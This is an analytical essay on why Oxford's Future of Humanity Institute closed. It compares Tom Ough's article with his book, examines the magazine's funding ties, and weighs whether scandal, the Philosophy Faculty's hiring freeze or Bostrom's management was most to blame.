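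Ough also left some material from the Asterisk article out of the book. In the article, Bostrom said he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were making the work harder. This means he thought the institute's last four years or so had not been worth the struggle. The book reports only that the closure came as a relief to Bostrom. Ough also replaced the mention of Singh's 22-hour days with a joke about her working hours, and reworded his remark that Elon Musk's enthusiasm was a hazard to FHI's reputation. In the book, that enthusiasm "would later be used against FHI", which moves the blame from Musk to the institute's critics.

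These cuts make the book a little kinder to FHI, but it includes an attack on the research by Cremer that is harsher than anything in the article. She also called Bostrom's leadership autocratic. Some of the changes are ordinary editing. Ough corrected the date, from 2001 to 2003, of Bostrom's argument that we may live in a computer simulation. He also introduced a mistake by writing that Torres found the 1996 email 17 years later, when the gap was 26 years.

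In both versions, Ough noted that a similar body, the Global Priorities Institute, had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy. The book came out on 17 July 2025, and the institute closed at the end of that month, so it no longer works as an example of an institute that learned to live with the Faculty. The institute did not give a reason on its website, so its closure does not show that the same bureaucracy was responsible.

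### How independent Ough was

FHI's former staff clearly like Ough's version. Their website links to both pieces, and Bostrom hosts the chapter on his own site with Ough's permission. This is weak evidence of bias, since people often recommend accurate accounts of themselves as well as flattering ones. The magazine's funding is a more serious concern.

Asterisk is part of the effective altruism (EA) world, which FHI helped to create. Its editor, Clara Collier, introduced it as a magazine of ideas "from in and around the EA community". Open Philanthropy gave it $730,000 to launch and later another $937,231 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). A third grant, of $1,134,769, came in May 2024, a month after FHI closed and six months before Ough's article appeared (Open Philanthropy, *Obelus — Asterisk*, 2024). The three grants total about $2.8 million. Open Philanthropy had also been FHI's largest donor.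 Ough said so in the article but did not mention that it also funded the magazine, which he should have disclosed to readers.

Nothing suggests that the foundation influenced what Ough wrote. He reported unflattering details, including FHI's poor reputation with administrators, the trips to see Sam Bankman-Fried and the complaints about Bostrom. The foundation more likely affected what he and his editors took for granted. Editors at a magazine with these origins would probably see little need to ask whether research on existential risk was worth doing, and the article includes no critic who raises the question.

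Ough had visited FHI as a young newspaper reporter in the mid-2010s, and in his book he made fun of how "breathless" he had been. The publisher's page for the book describes him as "embedded in this field of existential risk". After leaving the Telegraph in 2022, he worked for an organisation that advises philanthropists on how to tackle the most severe problems. These ties gave him access that Anthony lacked, and probably a good deal of sympathy for the people he interviewed.

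Ough was not a follower of effective altruism, however. In an online discussion of the book, he said the movement was "not very good at envisaging futures people actually want to live in". He preferred Anglofuturism, whose supporters hope new technology can revive Britain. They also give more weight to people's attachment to their own kin.

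## Who was to blame: the explanations tested

Journalists and former staff have blamed FHI's end on the scandals, on an obstructive Faculty and on FHI's own poor management. Most of the evidence comes from Ough's interviews, much of it from anonymous sources. The Faculty has never publicly explained the freeze or its decision on the contracts, so every account of its motives comes from other people.

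### Scandal

The main problem with the claim that scandal destroyed FHI is the timing. FHI's own closing statement and Final Report both say the freeze began in 2020, and Ough places it late in that year. An anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023 already described the freeze as a few years old, so the institute did not invent the date afterwards. Sam Bankman-Fried's business collapsed about two years after the freeze began, and Bostrom's 1996 email became public in January 2023, so neither event can have caused it.

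Much of FHI's decline also came before them. The AI governance team left in 2021, and by June 2022, when Tanya Singh resigned from operations, the staff had shrunk to its 2017 size.

In *Death in academia*, published about two weeks after the closure, Demarty (2024) pointed out the order of events. He was writing for the Weekly Worker, a Marxist newspaper, and had no wish to protect the institute because he thought its kind of research was worthless.

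The dates rule out two events as causes, but the philosophers might already have disliked FHI's ideas in 2020. An unnamed former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university had a "weird beef" with the movement, apparently out of personal grudges. But if the philosophers disliked effective altruism, they tolerated it at the Global Priorities Institute, which the Faculty also housed and which employed William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders.

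The contract decision is different because the Faculty made it in late 2023, after both scandals. Émile Torres's remark to the Guardian about "the last straw" could apply here, though it was hearsay from someone outside the Faculty. Bostrom, however, reported that the university told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Ough added that Oxford has not contradicted this, but that is weak evidence because Oxford did not answer any of his detailed questions.

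Torres and Bostrom each had a reason to favor their own explanation. Torres had found the email and would naturally see the closure as a consequence of it, while Bostrom would rather blame bureaucracy than his own email. The university also had a reason to deny that the email led to the closure. It had cleared Bostrom of racism in August 2023 and would have struggled to justify closing his institute over the same email a few months later.

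The two versions conflict less than they seem. If the email was the last straw, the philosophers were already close to giving up on FHI. A document written by FHI itself also gives some support to the reason Bostrom reported. In it, Sandberg cited both the freeze and the Faculty's "limited faculty administrative capacity for hiring" to explain why so much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant remained unspent.

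The email could also have harmed FHI without being the reason it closed. Soon after it surfaced, Oxford told the Daily Beast that the university and the Faculty condemned the views in it "in the strongest terms possible". Bostrom was then suspended for months. Unnamed staff told Ough that the university refused to discuss FHI's future with them during this time, saying this was a matter for the director. According to the anonymous forum post, FHI's last full-time biosecurity researcher resigned and criticised Bostrom's attitude to social justice. So the institute probably lost staff and goodwill over the scandal when it had little of either left. The scandal may well have made the contract decision easier, but nobody has produced evidence that it was the deciding factor.

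### A hostile or rigid Faculty

The best-supported complaint against the Faculty is that a small grant took 308 emails to release. Sandberg recorded this in the Final Report without naming the administrator involved. Carrick Flynn, a Yale-trained lawyer who had first come to FHI as a volunteer, identified himself as that person on the Centre for Effective Altruism's forum. He wrote that the figure was not exaggerated and that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Neither man explained what the emails were about, so it is hard to tell how many a more careful applicant could have avoided.

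The unspent grant is a more serious matter. The source is the Final Report, in which Sandberg wrote that "a large part" remained but gave no figure. FHI could have used that money to keep going for some time without raising more, so the halt to hiring must have hurt it far more than the halt to fundraising. Ough reported that the Faculty occasionally relaxed the freeze after negotiation, which suggests that it wanted to control FHI's growth and had not yet decided to close it. Yet every former staff member he spoke to believed that the Faculty had designed these measures to throttle the institute. Their agreement shows how the freeze felt inside FHI, but they were guessing at the Faculty's motive.

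Hiring had been difficult in other ways. Sandberg wrote that FHI found it almost impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. He also complained that the insistence on conventional academic careers had sometimes stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. An unnamed member of Bostrom's team told Ough that they had once lost a recruit because the Faculty was slow. According to the Final Report, the governance team left the university to escape such restrictions and did very well outside it.

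Jan Kulveit's story, which he told under his own name, shows the harm the delays could do. During the first wave of COVID-19 he led a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day and produced analysis for officials in several governments. He wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A funder offered the money, but the expansion never happened. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit meant to use it to hire outside software engineers.

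FHI's staff believed that such delays were costing "present-day lives", as Ough put it in his book, but he gave no evidence that better forecasts would have changed what governments did. The episode is also weak evidence of hostility. Kulveit wanted to warn of the second wave, so he probably ran into the problem before the freeze of late 2020. He blamed a mismatch between the speed of a crisis and the speed at which universities process grants.

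Several unnamed staff said relations began to decline in 2018, when Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty. Bostrom would not discuss individuals, but he told Ough that by 2019 or 2020 there were new rules and procedures meant "to throw sand into the gears". Relations may well have worsened then, but 2018 was also the year FHI received its largest grant, launched its programme for research scholars and began funding doctoral students. Any new chair might have tightened the rules for an institute growing that fast, whatever he thought of its research.

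To save the institute, FHI's senior staff discussed hiring a chief executive to manage it while Bostrom directed its research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, and moving to the Faculty of Physics. Talks with Physics came to nothing, and the staff suspected that the philosophers had sabotaged the move. Ough did not name the staff who suspected this and offered no evidence for it. It is also puzzling why the philosophers would have blocked the move, since a Faculty that wanted to be rid of FHI could have let Physics take it. Perhaps somebody in Philosophy told Physics frankly what FHI was like to manage, which would have looked like sabotage to FHI's staff.

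The governance team had already shown that leaving Oxford could work. FHI's remaining staff were reluctant to follow because they valued their connection to the university, so the Faculty was not the only reason they stayed.

The university handled the closure badly. In March 2024, a few months after the contract decision, an IT worker interrupted the researcher Lewis Hammond at his desk to tell him that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Hammond, who told this story himself, said he wasn't surprised to hear the news that way.

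### FHI's own management

The most detailed criticism of FHI's dealings with the Faculty comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who worked there from 2011 to 2015. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum after the closure, he wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough quoted the line and attributed it to him. That fits the profile of the forum account, Sean_o_h, whose owner directs a programme on AI at Cambridge, as Ó hÉigeartaigh does.

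Ó hÉigeartaigh said, for example, that when he arrived, his colleagues thought of the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. He began meeting the man once a month and found that FHI could do nearly all of it if it followed the proper process or told the right person first. FHI's failure to do this had made a lot of extra work for the administrator. After the meetings began, the administrator often worked overtime to help FHI, and on one Easter Monday he sorted out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

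This first-hand testimony is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Faculty was hostile from the start. The witness is also hard to dismiss as disgruntled, since Sandberg called him "our very capable administrator" in the Final Report. But he left five years before the freeze, and he accepted that the two sides may later have become too angry for monthly meetings to help. He also thought Oxford had behaved very badly at times, but he still expected Bostrom's handling of the relationship to prove the largest single cause of the closure.

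Flynn divided the blame differently, but he thought his former colleague's view should be taken seriously. He compared managing the relationship to standing between "a belt grinder and another bigger belt grinder", the smaller presumably being FHI.

Owen Cotton-Barratt made similar criticisms from inside the institute in August 2021. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put little effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute. The evidence is good because the letter has a named writer, and Ough read it and discussed it with him. Cotton-Barratt sent the letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies, and somebody else passed it to the Faculty.

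Bostrom called the letter well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and said it had set FHI back administratively by about a year. In the remarks that Ough printed, he objected to how widely Cotton-Barratt had shared the criticism but did not say that it was wrong. The letter cannot have caused the freeze, which came first. But the Faculty learned from it that one of FHI's senior people shared some of its complaints. Sandberg also partly agreed with the complaints, writing that FHI had "somewhat failed" to grow without problems such as a lack of delegation.

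Carla Cremer, the former research scholar who also criticised FHI's research, blamed Bostrom's character. She told Ough that stubbornness might be desirable in a philosopher, but not in the head of an institute that had to survive in a very political place. Ó hÉigeartaigh held a kinder version of this view. He believed the same stubbornness had protected FHI's intellectual independence, and wished Bostrom had saved it for such matters.

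Many of FHI's known offences were small. The university told staff off for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. An unnamed source told Ough that FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty paid the monthly charges. Ough called the incident representative in his article but left it out of the book. If it was typical, the Faculty's irritation is easy to understand, but such offences hardly justify stopping an institute from hiring.

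FHI's appeal to the vice-chancellor, the head of the university, was much riskier. The institute asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to tell the vice-chancellor that FHI should have more autonomy. Unnamed staff in Ough's account said this was not well received. Ough gave no date for the request, so it is unclear whether it came before the freeze. Either way, FHI was using a donor's money to bypass the people who controlled its hiring. Sandberg may have had this in mind when he admitted to "serious missteps" in FHI's communications with the university.

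The anonymous forum post gives the only specific public reason for the freeze. Its writer says that the Faculty barred FHI from hiring until FHI fixed its administrative problems, and that Bostrom had by then gone through five to ten administrators in a decade because he micromanaged them. The writer seems to have known FHI well, but gave no source and was arguing that Bostrom should resign as director. If the claim is true, FHI could have ended the freeze by fixing those problems, and its failure to do so in three years needs explaining as much as the freeze itself.

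Even simple facts, such as the state of FHI's website, can support either side. Under the same post, a former employee criticised FHI for letting the site go out of date and adding no publications to it for a year. Sandberg wrote that FHI had "lost the ability to update the site in 2022", though he did not say how.

### A poor fit

Some former staff think FHI and the Faculty were unsuited to each other. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the Faculty valued papers published in prestigious journals and cited by other academics, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom made the same point about hiring. He said, with some exaggeration, that the Faculty would appoint somebody to teach ancient philosophy and 40 years later replace them with somebody else to teach the same subject, whereas FHI wanted to change its staff as its questions changed.

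Outsiders came to much the same view. Demarty suggested that FHI's mix of disciplines did not suit a Faculty devoted to highly technical philosophy. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician and friend of Sandberg, speculated from his own way of thinking and said he had no inside knowledge of FHI. He wrote that to people like him, even a tiny reduction in the risk of catastrophe seems so obviously important that defending the work by ordinary academic standards feels almost perverse. They may therefore neglect the rituals their colleagues care about, until relations collapse.

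A poor fit does not by itself explain the timing, because FHI had been an odd presence in the Faculty since 2005. On his personal blog, Sandberg pointed to FHI's growth. He compared Oxford to a coral reef, built up haphazardly and full of holes where colourful fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that had outgrown its hole. It had to either stay exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours. This matches the dates well, since the trouble grew worse just as FHI approached its peak of around 40 staff. Large unrestricted grants had also freed it from producing the kind of work that other philosophers would recognise.

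The comparison somewhat understates the responsibility of everyone involved, though. A fish cannot help growing, but Bostrom chose how much time to give the Faculty, and the Faculty chose to impose the freeze. A poor fit explains why there was so much friction, but not why nobody reduced it, as Ó hÉigeartaigh had once done with a monthly meeting.

The Global Priorities Institute is a useful test because it studied related questions in the same Faculty. Ough described it as "less zany than FHI and more academically legible", and pointed out that it had survived. Its unexplained closure in 2025 weakens that point, but the contrast with FHI during the freeze is still relevant. In early 2023 the head of another research organisation wrote on the forum that the Global Priorities Institute was still hiring and running events, which FHI could not do.

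The Faculty could therefore work with an institute of this general kind, at least for some years, so its rules alone cannot explain what happened to FHI. The comparison can't show whether FHI's unusual research or its management made the difference, because the two institutes differed in both. If the Global Priorities Institute also closed because of trouble with the Faculty, the case against the Faculty is much stronger.
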